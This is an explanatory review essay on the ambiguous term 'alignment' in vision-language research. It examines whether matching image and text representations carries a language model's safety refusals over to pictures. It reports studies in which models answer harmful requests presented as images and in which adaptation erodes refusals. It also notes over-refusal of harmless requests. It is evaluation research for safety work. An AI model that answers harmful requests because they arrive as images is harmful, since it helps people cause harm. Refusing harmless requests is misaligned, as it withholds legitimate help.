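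*VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "multimodal alignment methods" to mean ways of training a model to respond safely, which it describes in brackets as "trained with image-text pairs". Its "textual alignment methods" have the same aim but use only text, so "multimodal" describes the training examples, not the things being matched. *DA-DPO* uses the term differently. It states that "most multimodal alignment methods adopt the standard DPO objective", and its own aim is to reduce hallucination.

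Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, use "multimodal alignment" for the match between a model's representations of images and text. *Anamnesis* (2026), which presents a platform for simulating survey respondents, has a section headed "Multimodal Alignment" on how closely a model's choices of cartoon captions match the public's. The researchers tested this on 49 *New Yorker* caption contests. Giving the simulated respondents life stories raised the average share of their votes for the public's favourite from 52.0% to 59.8%.

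Proper names can clash too. Re-Align is both the name of Xing and colleagues' preference-training method and the short name of a workshop on representational alignment at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. At the 2026 workshop, Yun, Kalluri and colleagues presented a way to make the layout of a model's image vectors resemble that of its text vectors (*Representational Space Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Someone searching for "Re-Align" and "vision-language" could easily find both papers. Both groups also say their methods improve "cross-modal alignment", but Xing and colleagues mainly test answers about images, while Yun and colleagues also measure representations.

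Yun and colleagues abbreviate their method to RSA, which neuroscientists already use for representational similarity analysis.

### How could the wording be clearer?

The easiest way to separate the meanings is to add an adjective, as in "value alignment" or "representational alignment". This helps if everyone uses the adjective in the same way, but authors use "behavioral" and "multimodal" in different ways. New adjectives can make the confusion worse. *Alignment Games* (2026) helpfully distinguishes value and instruction alignment from representational, concept and abstraction alignment. But it then introduces "conceptual alignment" for whether a person and a system understand an important idea in the same way during a task, and few readers will guess that this differs from "concept alignment".

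Writers also tend to drop the adjectives that distinguish the two meanings. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) first distinguishes the alignment of a system's values from the alignment of its representations, but then calls models with human-like representations "human-aligned". A reader who sees only that term will probably think of values.

Using a different word from "alignment" is safer where a good one exists. "Faithfulness", "grounding" and "prompt adherence" are all more informative, and "hallucination" describes an error without assuming what caused it. But researchers can't easily rename "feature alignment" or revise the older papers that use it, and a new word can also acquire several meanings.

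The most informative way to keep the meanings apart is to state what is being aligned, to what, and by which measure. Muttenthaler and colleagues propose a detailed version of this for comparing representations, in which researchers report the data, the two systems, the measurements from each, how they turned those measurements into representations, and the function they used to compare the representations.

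Findings about alignment can depend as much on the measure as on what is compared. Wybitul and colleagues report that images and text are meaningfully aligned from a model's first layer. In the system Lee and colleagues built, the average image and word vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions when they entered the language model. The two teams used different models and also measured different things. Wybitul and colleagues took the model's vector for a single concept, such as "Jupiter", and generated an image whose representation matched it. An image and a word can match in this way even if images and words are far apart on average, so the two results need not conflict.

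Researchers working on values also need to say whose values they mean. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* recommends stating what is being aligned, to what and for whom. It advises against the phrase "human values" where a study has only general preferences, unless the researchers can justify the step from preferences to values. Kirk and colleagues' proposals for reporting what raters judged serve a similar purpose. *Scopes of Alignment* (2025) adds that researchers should specify whether they are training a behaviour or a skill, for which audience, and whether the change should be permanent or last only for one task.

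Here is how the test works on the abstracts of three papers, with missing details filled in from the papers themselves:

| Paper | What is aligned | To what | By which measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Distances between a model's image vectors | Distances between its vectors for the captions | Shared nearest neighbours |
| Xing and colleagues | A model's answers about images | A more advanced model's answers about the same images | Tests of hallucination and of general questions about images |
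| Hu and colleagues | A model's answers to potentially harmful requests | A standard of safe conduct | The share of answers that a judge model considers safe |

Yun and colleagues' abstract does best. It makes clear that they want the "relative geometry" of the image vectors to mirror that of the text vectors, and omits only the name of the measure. The training objective is just as specific. If $K_V(i,j)$ is the distance between images $i$ and $j$, and $K_T(i,j)$ is the distance between their captions, the added loss for $N$ pairs is

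$$L_{\text{RSA}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(K_V(i,j)-K_T(i,j)\big)^2$$

If two photographs are 0.9 apart and their captions are 0.4 apart, that pair adds $0.5^2$, or 0.25, to the sum. The loss is lower when the distances match, so a photograph doesn't have to end up near its own caption. The formula makes it clear that "alignment" here doesn't refer to human values.

In their abstract, Xing and colleagues mention "preference signals" without saying whose preferences they are, and they end by calling the work a significant step in "aligning multimodal LLMs". Their tests can support the narrower claim that the method makes a model's answers match images more often.

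Hu and colleagues' abstract makes clear that the subject is safety but doesn't specify the standard. In their experiments on earlier benchmarks, they used a safety classifier called LlamaGuard to determine which answers were safe. Naming the classifier lets readers judge whether its standard is a good one, and a reader who disagrees with that standard could also disagree with the results.

### Who needs the extra words?

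Specialists usually don't mark which meaning they intend. When Yu and colleagues write about aligning feature spaces in a paragraph on pre-training, no one in the field will think they mean ethics. Machine learning has many words like this, such as "kernel", which can mean a similarity function, a small image filter or a program that runs on a graphics chip, and rarely causes trouble. Spelling out every sense would make papers longer and duller. Clearer wording also wouldn't fix every mistake specialists make, since a reader can know exactly what POVID's developers meant by "modality alignment" and still lack the evidence that it improved.

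People outside the field have less context for telling the meanings apart. Newcomers often start with surveys, and someone who learns "behavioral alignment" from Shu and colleagues will misread Muttenthaler and colleagues. Officials and journalists may see only an abstract or a company's summary. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) calls CLIP and SigLIP 2 "explicitly aligned VLMs", meaning that their developers trained them to match images and text. A policy adviser could reasonably think this meant the models had gone through safety training. It is unclear how often such misunderstandings happen.

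Ambiguous terms also make literature searches less accurate. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* searched 37,260 abstracts from language-research venues for at least two of seven keywords, including "alignment", "value" and "feedback". The search found 1,089 papers, and software removed groups that were clearly off topic, leaving 790. Annotators read those titles and abstracts and judged only 497 to be about alignment in the intended sense. "Value" and "feedback" contributed to the irrelevant results too, since they have many ordinary uses. But a similar search of vision-language research might well return a larger share of irrelevant papers, because matching images with text, also called "alignment", is such a common topic there. Requiring a narrower term such as "hallucination" or "refusal" would help, although the search could then miss papers that call hallucination "misalignment".

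## Does a closer match between image and text make a model safer?

A closer match between image and text might make a vision-language model safer, even if nobody had trained it to refuse dangerous pictures. The language model inside it has usually had safety training before it processes any pictures, so it may refuse a written question about how to hurt someone. If the projector turned a picture of a weapon into vectors much like those for the word "weapon", the language model might respond to the picture as cautiously as it does to the word.

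The idea that a closer match between image and text makes a model safer is the strongest case for a real link between cross-modal alignment and value alignment. It has a proposed mechanism, and researchers have tested it by changing how closely image and text match and counting the model's unsafe answers.

### Refusing words but not pictures

In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 images of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography. They had a model write a caption for each, which gave them pairs with roughly the same content. They then gave three vision-language models either the image or the caption and asked for a description of the harmful content. A judge model decided whether each response was toxic, and a response that wasn't counted as a successful defence, in effect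 a refusal. These are the refusal rates, in percent:

| Category | Input | LLaVA-1.6 | InstructBLIP | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Caption | 51.94 | 39.27 | 86.90 |
| Guns | Image | 1.95 | 0.75 | 5.72 |
| Cigarettes | Caption | 22.84 | 15.76 | 82.80 |
| Cigarettes | Image | 0.17 | 0.00 | 4.41 |
| Average of all seven | Caption | 33.05 | 22.78 | 74.63 |
| Average of all seven | Image | 0.85 | 0.42 | 4.55 |

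Learning to process images left LLaVA-1.6's refusals for text almost unchanged, but those refusals did not extend to pictures. Its language model refused 52.46% of the gun captions before developers joined it to an image encoder, and 51.94% afterwards.

These numbers may not measure safety. Describing a photograph of a cigarette harms nobody, and a blind person who asks what a picture shows needs the answer. The standard is also arbitrary. Qwen-VL-Chat refused about five times as many cigarette captions as InstructBLIP, but few people would call it five times as safe. Even describing a gun is very different from explaining how to fire it into a crowd. The test contained no harmless pictures, so it can't distinguish a careful model from one that refuses too much.

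Comparing the refusal rates for captions and images is more useful than looking at either rate alone. Even if a rule against describing cigarettes is unreasonable, a model that applies it to the meaning of an input should refuse the caption and the picture about equally often. The test is therefore a reasonable measure of whether refusals carry over from words to pictures, which is a narrower property than safety.

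### Where refusals start

Xu and colleagues then looked for the layers of the language model where a refusal begins. They applied the model's final output step to each intermediate layer $j$, which gives a provisional probability $P_j(x)$ for every possible next word $x$. The change from one layer to the next is

$$D_j(x) = \log \frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}$$

If the probability of "sorry" rises from 0.001 to 0.02, the change is $\log 20$, or about 3.0. The researchers defined the start of the refusal as the first layer where the log-probability of an apologetic word rose more than that of any other word. The model's attention to harmful words in the caption peaked at about the same layers. Hiding those words at these layers reduced refusals more than hiding them at other layers.

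In the same layers, the cosine similarity between the average vector for an image and the average vector for its caption was much lower than CLIP's similarity score for the pair. That comparison is weak because cosine similarities from two different models aren't on the same scale.

In the next, more informative experiment, the researchers added the average caption vector to every image vector, five layers at a time. The models refused many more images, especially when the vector was added in the layers where refusals start. The refusal mechanism therefore still works when the input is an image, provided the right signal reaches it. But that signal came from the captions, so the experiment partly amounted to giving the models the text.

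### Training the match

Xu and colleagues therefore tried to make the image produce that signal itself. Their method, TGA, retrieves a text related to each training image and has a model write a caption. It then adds a loss that pulls the image's vectors towards the caption's in every layer. Write $I_j$, $C_j$ and $R_j$ for the average vectors of the image, the caption and the retrieved text in layer $j$:

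$$L_{\text{guide}} = \sum_j \Big[-\cos(I_j, C_j) - \log \sigma\big(\cos(I_j, C_j) - \cos(R_j, C_j)\big)\Big]$$

The loss has two terms, and neither measures harm or refusal. The first rewards similarity between image and caption. The second has the same form as the DPO loss, and rewards the image for being closer to the caption than the retrieved text is. If the retrieved text has a similarity of 0.7 to the caption, and the image's similarity rises from 0.3 to 0.8, that layer's loss falls from 0.61 to −0.16.

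The trained model refused 30.83% of the gun pictures, compared with 1.95% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same language model. The trained model's average refusal rate across the seven categories was 21.2%, which is 63% of the rate at which the language model alone refused the captions. Scores on general tests of image understanding stayed about the same.

The researchers describe this as a transfer without any safety training on images. That is accurate, but the 1.158 million texts TGA retrieves from include 5,000 toxic ones. A picture of a gun could therefore bring in a harmful text, and the model might refuse because of that text. When the researchers removed the retrieved text, TGA still refused more pictures than LLaVA-1.5 did, so the text can't be the whole explanation. Giving retrieved text to LLaVA-1.5 made little difference.

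The pattern across categories fits the carry-over explanation well:

| Category | Captions refused by the language model (%) | Images refused after TGA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 52.46 | 30.83 |
| Knives | 45.91 | 29.42 |
| Insulting gestures | 43.18 | 22.73 |
| Alcohol | 32.52 | 17.92 |
| Pornography | 27.45 | 20.65 |
| Cigarettes | 22.57 | 17.29 |
| Blood | 12.31 | 9.48 |

The two columns have almost the same order, and the image rate never exceeds the caption rate. The language model seldom refused captions about blood, so there was little refusal behavior to carry over to images, and the finished model seldom refused pictures of blood.

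### The modality gap and unsafe answers

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) tests the same idea with requests for harmful help, which is closer to what most people mean by safety. It compares several models' modality gaps, measured by the Modality Integration Rate, with their unsafe answers to 750 harmful written requests, each paired with a related photograph. Models with larger gaps tended to give more unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.71 for the gap in the finished models and 0.78 for the gap after the first stage of training.

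These correlations rest on very few models. The paper counts five but names only four, and an appendix lists gap scores for five versions: four of LLaVA-1.5 and one of ShareGPT4V. For a correlation $r$ across $n$ independent models, the usual test statistic is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.71$ and $n = 5$, this gives 1.75 and a p-value of about 0.18. If the gap and unsafe answers were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 18% of the time. For 0.78, the p-value is about 0.12. Both p-values overstate the evidence, because the LLaVA versions come in pairs that share a first stage, so the five data points include only three different gap scores.

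The models also differ in size and training data. The 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA have smaller gaps than the 7-billion-parameter ones, and ShareGPT4V was trained on better captions. Size or data could affect both the gap and safety, even if the gap and safety don't affect each other.

Changing the gap in one model avoids most of these problems. Yang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with an additional penalty, a method they call ReGap, and compared it with ordinary LLaVA-1.5. The two had the same design and training data, so a difference in safety is much easier to attribute to the penalty. For an image with $m$ vectors $v_a$ and a caption with $n$ vectors $t_b$, the penalty is

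$$L_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert v_a - t_b\rVert^2$$

They applied the penalty only in the first stage of training, where the projector learns and the language model stays fixed. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests with related photographs fell from 68.3% to 52.0%, the 16.3-point improvement that the abstract reports. The average across all seven sets of tests fell from 50.4% to 44.8%. The language model alone, without images, averaged 12.4%, so the penalty removed 5.6 points, or about 15%, of the 38-point gap between the original vision-language model and the language model alone.

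ReGap worked better on other models. The average rate of unsafe answers fell by 8.9 points for ShareGPT4V and by 24.3 for MiniGPT-4, though the researchers tested MiniGPT-4 on only three of the seven sets. They also tested the component that Huang and colleagues had designed to narrow the gap in LLaVA-1.5. It reduced unsafe answers by 17.5 points on the set where ReGap did best, but by only 2.4 on average. Because the component narrows the gap in a different way, this result gives the theory some independent support.

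Combining ReGap with an image encoder trained to resist manipulated pictures lowered LLaVA-1.5's average to 33.5%. The paper's introduction describes such combinations as on par with text-only language models in safety, but 33.5% is almost three times 12.4%.

### What did the smaller gap change?

In three of the seven sets, the written request is itself harmful, and the picture only accompanies it. ReGap reduced LLaVA-1.5's unsafe answers on these by an average of 10.8 points. In the other four, where the harm is in the image and the words look harmless, the average reduction was 1.6 points, and two sets barely changed. The difference was similar but less extreme for ShareGPT4V, with reductions of 13.6 and 5.3 points.

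For LLaVA-1.5, then, most of the benefit came from refusing harmful text even when a picture accompanied it. That is useful, but it differs from recognising danger in the picture, which the carry-over explanation predicts.

The formula suggests a reason. The average squared distance between two groups of vectors equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of each group. The text vectors are fixed in this stage, so training can reduce the penalty by moving the image vectors closer to the text vectors or closer to one another. Either change could make a picture less disruptive to the language model without making the picture's meaning clearer. The captioning loss limits how similar the image vectors can become, since a model can't caption pictures whose vectors are all the same. ReGap scored slightly lower than ordinary LLaVA-1.5 on eight of ten general tests, by at most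 2.6 points.

Even a blank image can make a model less safe. *VLM-GUARD* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers rose from 15% to 34% when the same requests came with a blank image, and attributes the increase to the modality gap. But this result covers only one model, and newer research shows that a blank image can raise or lower the rate.

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings. They used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. A blank image made the models refuse more in 10 settings and less in 7, with no clear change in the other 5. An ordinary photograph usually had about the same effect as a blank image.

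Including harmless requests let them separate two things. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless ones, and $z$ the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Here $d'$ measures how well refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and $c$ measures how reluctant the model is to refuse anything. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, a blank image reduced refusals of harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3%, and refusals of harmless ones from 20.9% to 4.8%. The value of $d'$ barely changed, from 1.11 to 1.12, while $c$ rose from 0.25 to 1.10, so the model distinguished the two kinds of request as well as before but was much less willing to refuse either.

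In the earlier experiments, neither Xu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues reported how often their models refused harmless requests. A closer match between image and text may have helped the models recognise harm, or it may have made them more likely to refuse any request that came with a picture. The general tests show that the models didn't refuse everything, but those tests seldom include harmless questions that sound dangerous.

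The modality gap also doesn't fully explain the results. A second version of LLaVA-1.5, whose training included safety examples with images, refused 95.4% of harmful requests with a blank image and 87.2% without one. The two versions share a design, but adding the image moved their refusal rates in opposite directions, so the effect of an image probably depends a lot on what the model learned to do with images. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the gap, so it could still affect how much the refusal rate changes.

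### Adaptation can weaken the refusals

A closer match can only carry over refusals that survive the rest of training. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, found that many do not. They started with LLaMA-2 Chat, a language model with extensive safety training, and adapted it to images using LLaVA's training data. They first removed every example that automatic filters flagged as unsafe, to test whether harmful training data was to blame. They also tried adding the safety examples in VLGuard. All figures are percentages:

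| Model | Harmful answers, text tests | Harmful answers, image tests | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 10.4 | Not applicable | 68.0 |
| After adaptation | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| Safety examples afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 |

Adaptation made the model much more likely to answer harmful requests, even those without a picture. The adapted model also refused far fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The original model refused two-thirds of such questions, so some of that change is an improvement.

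This seems to contradict the finding that LLaVA-1.6 and two other models still refused harmful text requests. But the tests differed, since describing a picture of a gun isn't the same task as answering a harmful request. The models' starting points also differed. LLaMA-2 Chat answered few harmful requests before adaptation, so its refusal rate had more room to fall.

Lee and colleagues traced part of the loss of safety to layers 6 to 14 of the language model, which earlier research had linked to refusals. When they gave the original and adapted models the same harmful questions, the similarity between the two models' vectors fell to about 0.5 in these layers. Freezing layers 6 to 14 during training helped preserve safety, mainly on text tests. Freezing later layers didn't, even though those layers had changed more.

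So the damage probably comes from retraining the language model rather than from improving the match. ReGap narrows the gap while the language model is frozen, so that step cannot change the model's answers to text-only prompts. A developer could narrow the gap in the first stage and weaken the model's refusals in the second, and many people would call the whole process "vision-language alignment".

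Lee and colleagues also argue that adaptation and safety training have divergent objectives. They gave one copy of the adapted model more practice at chatting about images and another copy safety training, then compared how the two processed harmful questions. The chat training barely changed the vectors, while the safety training changed them much more, especially in the higher layers. This is weak evidence of a conflict, because safety training is supposed to change how a model handles harmful questions. The table provides stronger evidence, since mixing the two kinds of training left the results on the text tests almost as bad as before, and doing safety training last made the model refuse too much.

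The conflict appears to be avoidable. The researchers averaged the parameters of the two copies, with a weight of 0.4 for the safety-trained copy and 0.6 for the chat-trained one. The merged model was about as safe as the safety-trained copy and kept most of the chat-trained copy's ability with images.

In their preference-training experiments, refusals learned from text carried over very little to images. Starting from a different adapted model, they applied DPO with text-only safety preferences. Harmful answers fell from 64.7% to 40.9% on text tests, but only from 95.4% to 90.8% on image tests. With preferences that included images, the rates were 19.5% on text tests and 14.0% on image tests.

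### Newer tests of carry-over

Later research has found the same weakness in newer models, though with many exceptions. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested three models that reason before answering, each with a written reminder to be safe. When harmful requests came in images instead of text, the share of successful attacks rose from 0% to 51.5% for LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision and from 2% to 21% for MiMo-VL-7B-RL.

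In the most detailed study, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues asked ten models the same neutral question about images of harmful scenes. Refusals ranged from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. The task differs from the one in the 2024 experiment, but the results show that near-zero refusal of harmful pictures is no longer typical. When the image contained harmful text instead of a harmful scene, refusals ranged from 61.7% to 100%, so the models seem to be more cautious about words, even inside a picture.

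Li and colleagues also searched for individual neurons, the small computing units in the network, that cause refusals. In each model they found between 48 and 130 for text, less than 0.01% of the total. When they replaced those neurons' activity with its average value on safe questions, refusals of harmful written requests fell by an average of 43 percentage points. Refusals of the harmful images fell by about 20 points, from an average of 65%. Some image refusals therefore depend on the mechanism for text, as the carry-over explanation predicts, but most remained. For images, they found between zero and nine equivalent neurons per model, with no consistent effect. They conclude that safety with images will probably need its own training signal.

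Li and colleagues also state that refusal depends mainly on the written request. Zhang and colleagues reject this because a blank image can change refusal rates by up to 34 points. The two results can be reconciled because Li and colleagues chose harmful requests that models already refused very consistently, which left little room for an image to matter. An image can change how likely a model is to refuse in general while making little difference in the clearest cases.

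Other studies also find partial sharing between text and images. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the difference between a model's vectors for refused and answered text requests with the change in its vectors when an image is added. Their average cosine similarity was 0.35, so they overlap but are far from identical. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that training on English safety examples improved safety on tests with images when the training updated only neurons that text and images share. This is more encouraging than the earlier result with text-only preferences, and it suggests that the carry-over from text to images depends on which parts of the model the training changes.

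Harmful images don't always get past a model's safety training more often than harmful text does. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), attacks succeeded 47.18% of the time when the harm was mainly in the text and 21.21% when it was in a purely visual image. The requests differed, so this doesn't show that the same content is safer as a picture.

Replacing images with written descriptions helped little when Lou and colleagues tried it on their questions about everyday risks, which suggests the trouble is not only that models handle images less carefully than words. InternVL2.5-8B-MPO and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not improve, and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B gained only about 4.75%. The captions often left out the small visual details that made a situation dangerous. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-turn conversations, found that stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.5 were more alert to risk with the image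 than with a written description of it. Forcing an image to resemble its caption could therefore remove the detail that should have prompted a warning.

A closer match also can't help when the model has already recognised the danger. Xiao and colleagues describe answers in which a model mentions something dangerous but misses what it means for safety, and they try to add that missing step with their method. In one example, the original model recognises a firearm, and the modified model also connects it with a risk and declines to help alter the firearm.

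The evidence suggests that a closer match can make a model safer if its language model already refuses certain requests, because it can help some of those refusals carry over to images. How many carry over depends on the design and on how much of the language model's caution remains after later training. A closer match cannot add refusals that the language model lacks. If developers had trained the language model to help with anything, a perfect match would carry over that willingness just as well.

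### Bias in CLIP-type models

The limits of a good match are easier to see in models like CLIP, because they have no safety-trained language model to rely on. They are trained to match pictures with whatever people wrote about those pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) gives the example of derogatory captions on pictures of women. If the data contains many such captions, a model lowers its loss by associating women with negative language. It then has good cross-modal alignment with its data but has learned something that most people would consider bad.

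One might hope that larger or more accurate models would learn less of this. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, examined 131 CLIP models with 26 tests of association. For a picture or word $w$, let $s(w)$ be its average cosine similarity to pleasant things minus its average similarity to unpleasant things. The size of the bias between groups $X$ and $Y$ is

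$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over } X \text{ and } Y}$$

If the average $s$ is 0.10 for pictures of young people and 0.04 for pictures of old people, with a standard deviation of 0.12, then $d$ is 0.5 in favour of the young.

The choice of dataset had a significant effect on bias, but the number of parameters and the amount of training data did not. Models trained on data that developers had filtered to improve accuracy tended to show more bias than models trained on CC12M, a dataset whose developers replaced people's names with a generic word.

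The paper also reports that bias often rises with accuracy, but the strongest correlations, from 0.44 to 0.82, came from tests of associations that few people would call social bias. These tests measured whether models associate flowers with pleasant things more than they do insects, or musical instruments more than weapons. For race, only one of the four kinds of test showed a significant correlation, of 0.35, and the results for age were mostly not significant. For gender, two correlations were negative, at −0.51 and −0.27. The tests count more positive associations with women as the usual stereotype, so more accurate models tended to shift towards more positive associations with men. The results give no reason to expect accuracy to remove social bias, but they don't show that accuracy generally makes social bias worse.

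Sarridis and Kompatsiaris (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, reached a similar conclusion about model size. They used "bias" more broadly, to include any misleading shortcut, such as identifying a type of car from its usual background. Across 194 models, the correlation between size and performance was 0.68 on ordinary image classification, 0.48 on a test with one misleading cue, and 0.05 on a test with several. Carefully selected training data improved results by up to 25%. This is compatible with the finding that filtered data is associated with more bias, because a dataset can teach a model to ignore a car's background and still teach it stereotypes about people.

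*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found that hateful content in captions increased when LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs. According to audits summarised in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, some larger models became 65% more likely to label pictures of Black men as criminals, and 69% more likely for Latino men, when trained on the bigger collection. Some smaller models became less likely to do so.

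LAION-400M shows how a good match can work against people's values. Its developers used CLIP to score every image and caption, and discarded pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) objects that CLIP already had offensive associations. In a test by CLIP's own developers, it gave pictures of Black people a label such as "animal" or "criminal" about 14% of the time. If CLIP associates a photograph with an insult, a caption containing that insult can score well enough to stay in the dataset, and training on that dataset will reward the next model for learning the same association.

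## Do human-like representations lead to human values?

Researchers can check whether a model and people treat the same things as similar, instead of comparing the model's images with its texts. Some think a model with human-like representations would be more trustworthy, or better at learning what people care about. The evidence comes from two kinds of experiment, one with pictures and one with written descriptions of actions.

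### Picking the odd one out

A common test in vision research shows a person three pictures and asks which is the odd one out. The answer also reveals which two pictures the person finds most alike. Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its research. Most people pick the starfish. Most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

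Researchers work out a model's choice from its vectors. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors for two images, their similarity is the dot product $S_{ij} = x_i^{\top}x_j$. The two images with the highest similarity count as the matching pair, and the third is the odd one out. The model's score is the share of triplets on which it agrees with people. Random guessing would score 33%. People often disagree, so no model can score 100%. The ceiling is about 67% for THINGS, a dataset of 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people made about pictures of 1,854 objects.

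Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used these choices to change how models represent images. They started with SigLIP because earlier research had found that models trained on both images and text tend to agree with people more than models trained on images alone do. Even so, SigLIP matched people's choices on only 44.2% of the THINGS triplets, so its skill at matching pictures with captions had not made it very human-like.

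The researchers kept SigLIP fixed and trained a simple transformation of its vectors, $x' = Wx + b$. For three images $i$, $j$ and $k$, the probability that the model treats $i$ and $j$ as the matching pair is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(S'_{ij})}{\exp(S'_{ij})+\exp(S'_{ik})+\exp(S'_{jk})}$$

where $S'$ is the similarity after the transformation. Suppose the similarities are 2 for the fox and the starfish, 1 for the fox and the cat, and 0 for the cat and the starfish. The model then gives the fox and the cat a probability of only 0.24. If training raises their similarity to 3 and lowers that of the fox and the starfish to 1, the probability rises to 0.84. The researchers trained the model to match estimated probabilities for all three pairs, so that it would also learn where people are unsure.

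This has the same form as the contrastive loss, except that pairs of images compete instead of captions. The data consist of human choices, as in preference training, but people chose the picture that was different rather than the one that was better.

The transformation raised SigLIP's score to 61.7%. THINGS contains too few images to retrain a whole model safely, so the researchers used the adjusted SigLIP as a teacher. It labelled 10 million triplets of ImageNet images to create a dataset called AligNet. The researchers then trained several other vision models to reproduce these labels, which imitate people's choices.

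To test the student models, the researchers collected new choices from 473 people. The students improved most on triplets from three broadly different categories. Before training, the models agreed with the majority of people on 36.1% to 57.4% of these, and the lowest score was barely better than guessing. Afterwards they agreed on 65.7% to 68.6%, while an individual person agreed with the majority of the others only 61.9% of the time. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruit of a similar colour or texture, but after training it placed them near other animals.

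### Are the adjusted models more trustworthy?

Lampinen and Greff call the work a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems" and describe the adjusted models as more reliable. Good evidence supports the claim of reliability, if it means accuracy under difficult conditions. When the models had to learn a category from a single labelled picture, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

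Another result is more relevant to trust. After training, the models were less certain about the triplets that people took longer to answer. For the broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose to about 0.5, from between −0.01 and 0.18 before training. A model that is unsure where people hesitate could be easier to work with, because it would be less likely to be confident about doubtful cases. But the test measured uncertainty about which pictures are alike, and the result may not carry over to uncertainty about medical advice.

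None of the experiments in the article measures harmful advice, honesty or refusals. The adjusted models turn images into vectors and don't advise anyone, so most tests of value alignment wouldn't apply to them. Someone could build one into an assistant, but the assistant's behavior would depend on the rest of the system. If the three pictures were of a dagger, a kitchen knife and a spoon, we couldn't infer much about whether an assistant would help someone commit a stabbing from whether the model grouped the kitchen knife with the dagger or with the spoon.

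Muttenthaler and colleagues make a fairly modest claim about safety. They say that concerns about trustworthiness and safety make it important to find out why AI systems fail, and that their method offers a way to fix one deficiency. They also warn that the method ignores context, that people from different cultures may represent things differently, and that human judgement is full of flaws. However, the abstract ends with the hope of more "human-aligned artificial intelligence systems", a phrase that readers could easily take to be about values. Two press releases from partner institutions go further in their titles, *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (Max Planck Society) and *When AI “thinks” like us* (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences), although judging which pictures are alike is only a small part of thinking.

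### Do shared concepts have to come first?

There is also an argument that human-like concepts are necessary for value alignment, even if they aren't enough for it. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, make the case roughly as follows:

1. What people value depends on the concepts they use to understand the world.
2. Their actions therefore reflect both their values and their concepts. A person who is unaware of a bike lane might stand in it without wanting a bicycle to hit them.
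3. A system that learns values by watching people has to assume something about how they understand their situation.
4. If that assumption is wrong, the system may explain their actions by values they don't hold.

They conclude that a system has to align its concepts with people's before it can align its values.

In their main example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

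The observer's method is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from someone's actions to the rewards they seem to be pursuing. If $\zeta$ is the path that Alice takes and $R$ is what she finds rewarding, the standard version uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid \zeta) = \frac{P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\zeta)}$$

It calculates $P(\zeta \mid R)$ on the assumption that Alice understands the streets perfectly. Rane and colleagues instead infer her rewards together with $\tilde{T}$, her own simplified understanding of where she can go:

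$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \;\propto\; P(R, \tilde{T})\;P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The observer scores every combination of rewards and understanding this way, then scales the scores so that they add up to 1.

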